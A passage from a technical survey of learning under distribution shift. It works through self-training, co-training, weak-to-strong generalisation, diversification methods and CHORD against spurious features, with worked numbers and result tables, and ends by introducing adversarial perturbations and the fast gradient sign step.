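This becomes positive at a core margin of about 0.8 when σ is 0.5, and about 1.3 when σ is 1. The more a classifier relies on the spurious feature, the stronger the core evidence has to be before self-training starts to correct it.

Across a dataset, inputs with strong core evidence reduce w₂ and ambiguous ones increase it. Chen and colleagues give two examples in which the increase is larger. In one, the source classifier ignores the core feature, so every input has μ = 0 and self-training can only increase the spurious weight. This is unlikely in practice because such a classifier would be no better than chance on the target data.

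In the other example, 95% of inputs have a core margin of 10 in one direction or the other, and 5% have a margin of zero. With no spread, the average loss is 0.050, the same as if every input had a margin of 3, but raising σ to 1 now cuts it to 0.026. The confident inputs are so far from the boundary that the spread hardly affects their loss, so almost all of the drop comes from the ambiguous 5%. The condition on the shape of the groups excludes this case by requiring enough inputs between the two extremes.

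For self-training to shrink the weight on a spurious feature, the feature must also vary in the unlabelled data, and its variation must be unrelated to the label. If a new hospital opens every note with the same template, the boilerplate adds the same amount to every score. It adds no spread, so there is no pressure to shrink its weight. If the boilerplate is still correlated with the diagnosis, it moves scores in the direction of the label. Moving a score from 3 to 3.5 reduces the loss from 0.050 to 0.030, which creates pressure to keep the weight. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting large, diverse unlabelled datasets, which are more likely to meet both requirements.

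### Coloured digits and hair colour

Experiments tested the theory on neural networks trained on data with artificial shortcuts. One used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The labelled set had 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly. The 57,000 unlabelled photographs included men and women with various hair colours.

The other tests used coloured images of handwritten digits. In the ten-class version, each digit had its own narrow band of colour. Each source image had a colour from its digit's band with probability 0.95 or 0.97, and a random colour otherwise. Target images all had random colours. In a two-class version, which separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, colour was less closely linked to the class.

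| Task | Target accuracy before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, colour correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Two groups of digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

In CelebA, most of a random sample of the predictions that self-training corrected were for blond women, non-blond men, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. One would expect this if self-training had reduced the model's reliance on hair colour.

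The last row shows that self-training can succeed and fail on very similar source data. Colour alone would identify 95.5% of source digits in the version where self-training helped and 97.3% in the version where it hurt. The source data gave no obvious sign of the failure, since the classifier that got worse had scored 98% on source test images before self-training.

To examine the mechanism on the two-class digits, Chen and colleagues recoloured each of 10,000 test images 1,000 times and recorded the mean and spread of the network's scores for each image. The theory predicts that self-training moves the mean further from zero without changing its sign, and reduces the spread. This held for 9,251 images, but the predicted class of most of these never changed. Self-training corrected 349 wrong predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong, and the theory accounted for 316 of these 435 changes,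 or 73%.

Self-training also makes some correct predictions wrong. If the network interprets a digit's shape as weak evidence for the wrong class, the colour can still tip the prediction to the right one. When self-training reduces the influence of colour, the network follows the shape and gets the digit wrong. Self-training therefore reinforces how the classifier already interprets the core features, including its mistakes.

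These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in nonlinear networks, but they provide less evidence about how often it operates outside the laboratory. The researchers chose a single shortcut, made it strong in the source data and randomised the digits' colours in the target data. Real shifts often change several features at once and leave part of the old correlation in place. The CelebA test is closer to a real shift, because its unlabelled photographs kept whatever correlation the full collection has between hair colour and gender.

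### Wider shifts

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tried self-training on a broader range of images. They adapted trained networks to unlabelled target images without using the original training data. In most tests they adjusted only the scale and shift parameters that follow each normalisation layer. A standard network has about 5,300 of these, and adjusting only them worked better than adjusting all 22.6 million parameters.

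They also replaced the usual loss with one that gives less weight to implausible labels. If the student gives a pseudo-label a probability of p, this loss is

(1 − p^q)/q

The new loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0. If p is the probability the student assigns to a label, the gradient that raises the label's raw score has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and p^q × (1 − p) under the new loss. With q = 0.7, the gradient for a label with a probability of 1% falls from 0.99 to 0.04, while the gradient for one with a probability of 90% falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. Labels that the student rates as unlikely therefore have little effect on its training, and the others affect it almost as much as before.

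On photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, the standard network's error relative to an older network's fell from 76.7% to 50.5% after adaptation. The error of a much larger network, already trained on pseudo-labels with the Noisy Student method, fell from 28.3% to 22.0%. Rusak and colleagues then tested six styles of image, and the table gives the absolute error rates before and after adaptation.

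| Style | Standard network | Noisy Student network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% → 37.3% | 29.2% → 27.9% |
| Paintings | 65.1% → 57.8% | 42.7% → 40.9% |
| Clip art | 76.0% → 63.6% | 45.0% → 37.9% |
| Sketches | 82.0% → 73.0% | 56.4% → 51.5% |
| Infographics | 89.6% → 85.1% | 77.9% → 94.3% |
| Quick drawings | 99.2% → 99.8% | 98.4% → 99.4% |

Rusak and colleagues suggest that the failures come from poor pseudo-labels, since the error rates on infographics and quick drawings were very high before self-training. This fits the requirement that the initial model be reasonably accurate, but it can't be the whole explanation. On infographics, the standard network started with more errors than the Noisy Student network and still improved, while the Noisy Student network got much worse.

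The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. As in co-training, wrong labels do less harm when they are random than when they follow a pattern. The standard network often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope", because it was partly classifying the style of the image instead of the object. If nearly all the images in a set have the same style, the style varies too little for Chen and colleagues' mechanism to remove the network's reliance on it.

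In an extreme case, the pseudo-labels contain no useful information. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify, self-training raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, which is about chance.

Self-training also helped when the training and test images came from different hospitals, but not on two tasks with a mixture of domains. A likely reason is that adjusting a few thousand scale and shift parameters can compensate for one consistent change, such as a different scanner, but not for many changes at once.

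Adaptation also raised the standard network's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 2.3% to 10.6% on the damaged photographs. Performance collapsed if training went on too long.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derive a similar pattern for linear regression with more features than examples. The first model trains on noisy labels, and each later one trains only on its predecessor's predictions for fresh inputs. Let τ be the number of features per example, minus 1. If the true signal lies along a direction with variance s, and all other directions have variance 1, each fit keeps a share

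s/(s + τ)

of the signal. With s = 25 and τ = 1, the first fit and five rounds of self-training together keep 79% of it. Over the same five rounds, the error due to noise in the original labels falls to 1/32 of its starting value. Early rounds therefore remove more noise than signal. Later rounds have little noise left to remove and continue to erode the signal, so the total error falls and then rises.

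A signal along a direction with variance 1 would have shrunk to less than 2% by then. The process preserves the directions in which the inputs vary most, and in this model the true signal lies in such a direction. Wu, Yang and Sun do not analyse spurious features, but their formula suggests that if backgrounds vary more than birds do, repeated self-training could preserve what a model has learned about backgrounds and lose what it has learned about birds.

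### Contrastive pretraining as a better start

If self-training needs a decent start, one remedy is to improve the features before pseudo-labelling begins. Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to distorted copies of the same image and different representations to different images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, combined it with FixMatch on eight benchmarks. They trained every network from scratch to separate the effect of contrastive learning from that of other pretraining.

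| Training | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 48.9% |
| With self-training | 57.0% |
| With contrastive pretraining | 62.4% |
| With both | 67.6% |

When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised average accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 80.1%.

Garg and colleagues explain the difference with a model much like that of Chen and colleagues. The core features separate the two classes by a margin γ on either side of zero. There are d spurious features, which match the label perfectly in the source data and are pure noise with a spread of σₛ in the target data. A classifier trained on unlimited source labels has a target accuracy of

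Φ(γ²/(σₛ√d))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With 20 spurious features, σₛ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the accuracy is 52%, and self-training leaves it near 50%. With γ = 1, the accuracy starts at only 59%, but self-training makes it nearly perfect.

This follows from the loss, exp(−|s|), and the fixed total length of the weights, which means that giving more weight to one feature leaves less for another. With all the weight on the core direction, every score is γ or −γ and the loss is exp(−γ), which is 0.61 for γ = 0.5 and 0.37 for γ = 1. With all the weight on the spurious direction, the scores follow a bell curve and the loss is 0.52. When γ = 0.5, the classifier that uses only the spurious direction therefore has the lower loss, even though it is useless. The correct classifier is still a local minimum, so self-training that started close enough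 to it would end there.

Contrastive pretraining can provide such a start. It favours features that differ a lot between images but little between distorted copies of the same image. In the model, this strengthens the core direction relative to the spurious one, because noise in the target data makes the spurious features less consistent. Some spurious signal remains, and a classifier trained on source labels still uses it. Self-training then removes most of this dependence.

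Garg and colleagues checked this account on the real benchmarks by freezing each network's features and retraining only its last layer. When they trained that layer on target labels, features from contrastive training gave about 14 points more accuracy than features learned without it. Self-training barely changed the accuracy of a last layer trained on target labels, but it improved the accuracy of one trained on source labels. Its main effect was therefore to help the classifier make better use of features it already had.

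The benchmarks behind these averages differed widely. Self-training alone raised accuracy from 20.9% to 38.0% on one and from 56.5% to 56.8% on a set of satellite images. Rusak and colleagues also found no improvement on two mixed-domain tasks, one of which includes these satellite images. The pretraining also had to include target images. When it used only source images, adding self-training raised the average only to about the level of contrastive pretraining on both source and target images.

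### Strong students and weak teachers

In the work described so far, the student is the same model as its teacher or the same kind of model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a more capable pretrained model trains on labels from a weaker one and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, and researchers study it partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

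In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study how a shortcut affects a student trained on a teacher's labels. The teacher trains on labelled data in which a minority group, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, makes up a share η_ℓ. It then labels a second dataset, in which the minority share is η_u, and the student trains on those labels. The gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's.

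Their theory covers a regression problem with a very large set of unlabelled data. Suppose the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, and the minority share in the test data is η_t. The expected errors are then proportional to

teacher: k + D(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student: 1 + D(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here D measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation, and k ≥ 2 reflects how complicated that representation is. With k = 2, D = 20 and balanced test data, a teacher with η_ℓ = 0.4 has an error of 2.2. A student has an error of 1 if its unlabelled data have the same minority share, and 2.8 if that share is 0.1. In the second case, it does worse than its teacher however many examples it gets.

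The formula depends on the difference between η_u and η_ℓ because a fitted regression is most accurate near the average of its training data. When the labelled and unlabelled sets have the same mix of groups, the unlabelled examples centre on the region where the teacher's labels are most accurate. The student can't reproduce how the teacher's errors vary between groups, so it learns roughly their average, which is smallest when the mixes match. If the teacher and student represent groups more similarly, the best value of η_u can move away from η_ℓ.

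Liu and colleagues then tested classification on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, with all ten pairings of five pretrained networks. They trained only the final layers and tested on balanced data. When the labelled data was balanced, raising the minority share of the unlabelled data towards balance increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. When the labelled data kept its original imbalance (a minority share of 5% or less), balancing the unlabelled data reduced the gain in 32 of 40 cases. Worst-group accuracy, available for three of the datasets, followed the same pattern in 29 of 30 cases with balanced labelled data and 22 of 30 with imbalanced labelled data. The cases are not independent, because they share the same five networks, but the direction of the effect is fairly consistent within each condition.

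### Retraining on the confident examples

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the student again on the unlabelled examples where it is most confident, using the teacher's labels. They use the same noise-tolerant loss as Rusak and colleagues. The method needs no information about groups. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and all three exceptions had imbalanced labelled data and balanced unlabelled data. The table gives the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

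| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Faces, with age and gender correlated | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Nine kinds of object on varied backgrounds | 11.7% | No defined worst group |

With imbalanced labelled data and balanced unlabelled data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Discarding minority examples still helped the worst group. The confident examples nearly always had correct labels, while many of the discarded ones did not. In this setting on Waterbirds, using all the unlabelled examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, and going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4.

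The remedy depends on the student's pretrained features, because the selected examples contain little direct information about the minority. It also requires choosing the share of examples to keep and the value of q. When Liu and colleagues needed validation data to tune a method, they took it from the balanced test collection. A user whose only labelled data are imbalanced would have to choose these settings some other way.

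### Should the unlabelled data match the labelled data?

Chen and colleagues require the unlabelled data to lack a correlation that the labelled data contain. Liu and colleagues find that a student usually gains most when the labelled and unlabelled data have a similar mix of groups. They kept the teacher's training data fixed while they varied the unlabelled data, so a smaller gain meant a less accurate student. The disagreement therefore isn't just about how the gain is measured.

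One important difference is that Chen and colleagues' algorithm relabels the data after each step, while Liu and colleagues' teacher labels everything once. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, as the weight on the spurious feature shrinks, the label for a duck in a forest can change from "landbird" to "waterbird", and the next step uses the corrected label. Suppose Liu and colleagues' teacher is wrong on 40% of minority images and 2% of majority images. If the minority share of the unlabelled data rises from 5% to 50%, the share of wrong labels rises from 3.9% to 21%. The procedure never corrects these labels, even in the retraining step.

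The theories also describe different kinds of error. In Chen and colleagues' model, the source classifier learns a false rule, and more labelled data of the same kind would not correct it. In Liu and colleagues' regression model, the label depends only on the core features, which are independent of the group. A teacher with unlimited labelled data would learn the right function whatever the minority group's share of the data, so the harm comes from having too few examples to estimate it well. Group features and labels are correlated in their classification experiments, but the theory explains those results only by analogy.

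Balanced unlabelled data still have an advantage in the regression model. If the teacher and student represent groups in unrelated ways, a student trained on balanced data has the same expected error on both groups, even when its teacher trained on imbalanced data. But the student's overall expected error can be higher than it would have been with matched data.

Both papers also agree that the starting labels matter. Chen and colleagues' method reduced accuracy on the more strongly coloured digits, even though the target colours were random. Before self-training on a more varied dataset, it would therefore be sensible to hand-label a small sample of it, including cases where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the classifier is wrong on most of those cases, self-training may make it rely more on the shortcut, however varied the unlabelled data are.

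## A spurious feature as the second view

In self-training, a single classifier uses core and spurious features together. Co-training could put the core features, such as the bird in a photograph, in one view and the spurious features, such as the background, in the other. A spurious feature can meet co-training's independence assumption, but whether a classifier trained on it gives the other classifier correct labels depends on the unlabelled data.

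### Independence as a causal graph

Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are independent given the label. This holds if the label is the common cause of both views and nothing else connects them:

X₁ ← Y → X₂

Other causal structures may or may not make the views independent given the label.

| Causal structure | Example | Independent given the label? |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes both views | A disease causes a rash and, separately, a fever | Yes |
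| One view causes the label, which causes the other view | A gene causes a disease, which causes a fever | Yes |
| A hidden factor also affects both views | A university's name appears on its course pages and in links to them | No |
| One view also affects the other | People copy a page's title into their links | No |
| Both views cause the label | Applicants pass if their test and interview scores add up to enough | No |
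| Both views affect which examples enter the dataset | A website rejects photographs in which the bird blends into the background | No |

In the fifth case, the label creates the dependence. An applicant who passed with a low test score must have had a high interview score, even if the two scores are unrelated among all applicants.

A spurious feature can satisfy the assumption too. In the hospital example, the diagnosis shapes the clinical wording and the hospital supplies the boilerplate:

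clinical wording ← diagnosis ↔ hospital → boilerplate

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the boilerplate carries no information about the clinical wording, as long as the hospital doesn't also affect that wording. The boilerplate can still be spurious, because its relationship to the diagnosis can change between datasets even if this independence holds within each one.

### Bird and background

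Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. A second classifier, which sees only the bird, trains on these labels. The unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background depends on whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, but not on anything else about its appearance.

If the background matches the bird in a fraction m of photographs, a duck gets the label "waterbird" with probability m and "landbird" with probability 1 − m. The difference, 2m − 1, is the signal the bird classifier can learn from.

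| Background matches the bird | Signal | What the bird classifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | The correct labels |
| 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| 10% | −0.8 | The reverse of the correct labels |

At a 95% match, the classifier learns that ducks are waterbirds and can correctly label ducks in forests, all of which its teacher gets wrong. With enough photographs and recognisable birds, it can approach 100% accuracy. At a 10% match, its accuracy approaches zero, which is worse than its teacher's. The closer the match is to 50%, the more photographs it needs to detect the pattern.

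Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version of the favourable case. If the views are independent, the first classifier is weakly useful, and the two classes are distinct enough in the second view, then some algorithm approaches the best possible performance as the data grow. The classes are distinct enough if each has some inputs in the second view that the other never produces.

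The bird classifier's input must exclude the background. The background predicts these pseudo-labels perfectly, so a classifier trained on whole photographs could fit them without using the bird.

A user may be able to detect the 10% case without new labels. If a bird classifier trained on source data disagrees with the background classifier on about 90% of the target photographs, the relation between bird and background has probably changed. But the user can't tell from the disagreement which classifier is wrong.

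Even at 95%, the spurious feature can still affect the final prediction, because Blum and Mitchell's final classifier multiplies the probabilities from the two views. Suppose the bird classifier gives a blurry duck in a forest a 70% chance of being a waterbird, and the background classifier gives it 5%. The combined odds are 7/3 × 1/19, or a probability of about 11% for "waterbird", so the final classifier mislabels the duck. Using the bird classifier alone would avoid this error but discard information. If 90% of forest images in the target data show waterbirds, the correct combined probability is about 95%.

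### Relearning how the spurious feature relates to the label

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, reverse the roles in the thought experiment. A classifier on stable features labels the target data, and a second classifier uses these labels to learn what the unstable features mean there. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, makes three assumptions about the stable features S and the unstable features U:

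- **Stability.** P(Y | S) is the same in the source and target data.
- **Complementarity.** S and U are independent given the label within each dataset.
- **Informativeness.** S is at least somewhat predictive of the label in the target data.

The first assumption differs from the earlier definition of a core feature, which keeps P(S | Y) fixed. Patients with the condition may be described the same way at every hospital, but if the condition is more common at one of them, the same clinical phrase can indicate it with a different probability there. The phrase is then core but not stable in the sense of the first assumption.

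To see why complementarity matters, suppose someone sets two switches by tossing coins. One lamp lights only when both switches are on, and another lights only when the first is on and the second is off. Both lamps have the same relation to the first switch, so someone who knows only that relation and sees only the switches can't tell how either lamp depends on the second switch.

The method has five steps:

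1. Use several labelled source datasets to find stable features and train a classifier on them.
2. Adjust its probabilities so that they match how often it is right.
3. Use these probabilities as soft labels for the target data.
4. Train a classifier to predict those labels from the unstable features alone, then correct its output for errors in the labels.
5. Combine the two classifiers.

Step 4 excludes the stable features because they already predict their own pseudo-labels as well as possible. If the two classifiers were trained together on these labels, the optimal contribution from the unstable one would be zero.

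For the correction, let Ŷ be a pseudo-label drawn at random from the stable classifier's probabilities. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that get the right pseudo-label. Under complementarity, these shares don't depend on U, so

P(Ŷ = 1 | U) = ε₁ P(Y = 1 | U) + (1 − ε₀) P(Y = 0 | U)

Solving for the true label gives

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Estimating the two shares requires no target labels. If p is the stable classifier's probability of class 1, then ε₁ is the average of p² divided by the average of p, and ε₀ is the same ratio with 1 − p in place of p.

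Suppose the shape of a digit indicates the right class 75% of the time, and its colour is red or green. With two equally common classes, a random pseudo-label is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. If only 10% of red digits in the target data belong to class 1, then 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375, or 40%, of them get the pseudo-label 1. The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10

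Step 5 multiplies the odds from the two classifiers and divides by the overall odds of class 1, which are 1 here. For a red digit whose shape indicates class 1, the resulting odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a 25% chance of class 1. Without the correction, the odds would be 3 × 2/3 = 2, or a 67% chance. The uncorrected classifier would follow the shape and be right 75% of the time, while the corrected one follows the colour and is right 90% of the time.

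### Results on coloured digits and real images

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two classes (0–4 and 5–9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour is more informative than shape in the training data but can have any relation to the label in the target data. The table compares four classifiers. The stable one comes from invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source dataset.

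| Colour matches the label | Ordinary training | Stable classifier | Stable classifier after plain self-training | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

Plain self-training did almost as well when colour was highly informative in either direction, so much of the gain seems to come from starting with a stable classifier. The full method was safer when colour was uninformative. In the 10% case, self-training the ordinary classifier lowered its accuracy from 16.4% to 9.9%, because its pseudo-labels mostly followed the old colour rule.

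In a separate comparison, adapting without the correction raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.0%, and adding the correction raised it to 83.4%. Adjusting the stable classifier's probabilities and repeating the procedure for five rounds, with the combined classifier supplying the new labels, raised accuracy to 88.7%, close to the 89.0% from adapting with true labels. The theoretical guarantee covers only the first round. Eastwood and colleagues also used labelled test-domain data to choose the settings for the initial training, which is standard for the benchmark but impossible for a user without such labels.

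The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On a mix of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added between 2 and 3 points when each style in turn was the target. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the method scored 90.3% and ordinary training 90.2%, after careful tuning had raised the ordinary result by about 20 points. The gain there was small because the method builds on the stable classifier, which was no better than the ordinary one.

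Complementarity may not be necessary. The method also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on synthetic data in which the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, which violates complementarity. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the target data, or that some weaker condition is enough. They think the greatest practical challenge may be finding a stable, well-calibrated classifier.

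Co-training needs a few labeled examples from the same distribution as the test data, and each of its two classifiers labels data to train the other. Stable Feature Boosting uses labeled examples from other distributions instead, and only the stable classifier's labels are used to train the other classifier. The method could even use a feature missing from the source data. For example, a classifier that predicts diabetes from age and genes could label new patients, and a second classifier could learn from those labels how glucose levels relate to diabetes.

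### Classifiers trained to disagree

Stable Feature Boosting requires several source datasets in which the spurious correlation varies. Two methods from 2022 work with a single source dataset, even if the spurious feature matches the label every time. They train several classifiers that all fit the source labels but make different predictions on unlabelled data. Co-training treats disagreement as a sign of error, but these methods use it to find a second feature that could explain the labels.

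Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with two or more final classifiers, called heads. Their method, DivDis, makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled target data as close to statistically independent as possible. It aims for independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another could be using the same feature in reverse. An optional loss term stops a head from giving every target input the same label. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled image of a cow in a desert could be enough to distinguish a head that classifies by animal from one that classifies by background.

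Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the classifiers one after the other. The first trains normally. The second fits the same labels while minimising

−log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

on unlabelled inputs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for each class. This loss is smallest when the classifiers confidently give opposite answers. The method is called D-BAT.

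DivDis and D-BAT both found core features that ordinary training missed. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched image from the Waterbirds training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. Pagliardini and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks. In the source data, each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. In the test data, the vehicle determined the label. Ordinary training scored 50%, which is chance, and D-BAT scored 73.3%. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles, D-BAT scored 58.0%.

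DivDis did less well on CelebA, with 55.0% worst-group accuracy. One competing method reached 81.1% when its settings were chosen using group labels, but only 40.6% without those labels. On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% and DivDis reached 90.4%. Since Eastwood and colleagues got 90.2% from well-tuned ordinary training, some of D-BAT's gain may be due to a weak baseline.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

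The two methods need different unlabelled data, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Let r be the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer.

- If r = 0, a correct classifier disagrees with the shortcut on every input, which is what D-BAT looks for.
- If r = 0.5 in both classes, a correct classifier's predictions are independent of the shortcut's, which is what DivDis looks for.
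- If r = 1, a correct classifier makes the same predictions as the shortcut, so disagreement can't help to find it.

Benoit and colleagues proved the first two results for a simple two-dimensional problem and found the same pattern on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 points when r moved away from a method's best value, and it fell to chance for both methods as r approached 1. Lee and colleagues had used unlabelled pictures in which digit and vehicle were uncorrelated, which is the best case for DivDis. A user who doesn't know r can't tell in advance which method to choose.

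Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that the second classifier finds the core feature. If labelled and unlabelled inputs look different, D-BAT's second model can learn to tell them apart and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce a new shortcut. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best choice of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

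### Views that propose groups

CHORD (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*) uses several views to find examples that conflict with a shortcut. It starts from a trained network, called the target model, and labelled examples with no group information. The views are representations of these examples from other pretrained networks, the target model's own features, and a rescaled version of those features.

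Each view divides every class in two. An example is an outlier if it lies closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. A duck in a forest may be an outlier because its background resembles the backgrounds of landbirds. The division could also reflect something irrelevant, such as the bird's pose, so CHORD tests it in the target model:

1. Rescale the target model's features to shrink the differences between the two parts of each class.
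2. Find the outliers that are now closest to the average of their own class.
3. Keep those that were also outliers in the target model's original features.
4. Retrain the model's last layer, drawing half of each batch from these examples and half from the target model's non-outliers.

If the division captures the background, shrinking the difference should move the duck back towards the other waterbirds. The method combines the evidence from all accepted views into sampling weights for the last step, then discards the other networks.

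Co-training uses a view to supply missing labels, whereas CHORD already has all the labels and uses a view to identify examples within a class that might form a neglected group. CHORD doesn't require the views to be independent given the label, and only the target model learns from the result.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The middle column shows the best result among competing methods without group labels. For the speech and X-ray datasets, Li and colleagues tested only one such method.

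| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competitor | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.1% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| CREMA-D (emotion in speech) | 59.6% | 60.6% | 67.0% |
| MEAD (emotion in speech) | 48.4% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.2% | 70.2% | 71.4% |

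CHORD did best in every row, but led by less than 1 point on the first four datasets. Its largest lead was on CREMA-D, where it improved on ordinary training whether the groups were defined by sex, race, either of two age divisions, or sex and race together. The improvement on chest X-rays came with a drop in average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. Training with group labels still gave better worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI (77.7%) and CheXpert (74.5%).

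On CelebA, replacing the divisions from all six pretrained networks with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the views supply useful information. The test in the target model also helped, raising worst-group accuracy from 77.1% to 83.4% when one random division was added to the model's own.

CHORD can't recover core features that the target model never learned, because it leaves everything before the last layer unchanged apart from the rescaling. It also considers only examples that are outliers in the target model's own features. If those features already place a minority example with its class, the other views can't add it.

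## Adversarial perturbation: changed inputs that keep their labels

Adversarial perturbation alters a labelled input so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. To make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l, they looked for a change r that minimises

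c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with every pixel of x + r between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them.

The search succeeded on every image tested. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hard to read, but about half of the predictions were still correct. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on different images.

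### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a model doesn't need to be complicated to have this weakness. Take a linear classifier with the score s = w·x + b and labels y of 1 or −1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇ₓ loss = −y w / (1 + exp(ys))

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

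x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss)

This is the fast gradient sign step. It moves the score towards the wrong class by

ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and the score is 1, which means a 73% chance of "waterbird". Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 2. The new score is −1, and the chance of "waterbird" is 27%. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by only 0.02.

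The step is the worst possible change of its size for a linear classifier, and a good approximation of the worst change for a neural network that is close to linear over short distances. With ε = 0.25, the step raised a linear classifier's error in distinguishing threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ordinary photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel could alter a large network's answer.

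### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers limit a perturbation δ by its norm, a measure of its size. The table compares three norms on an image with 10,000 pixels.

| Norm | Formula | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.01 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Σ\|δᵢ\| | Total change | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √(Σδᵢ²) | Straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | Largest change to any pixel | 0.01 | 1 |

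The choice of norm determines which attacks a model has to withstand. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack on a linear classifier changes every pixel with a nonzero weight, while under an ℓ1 limit it changes only the pixel whose weight is largest in absolute value. Neither norm distinguishes pixels of the object being classified from pixels of the background.

### Training on the worst case

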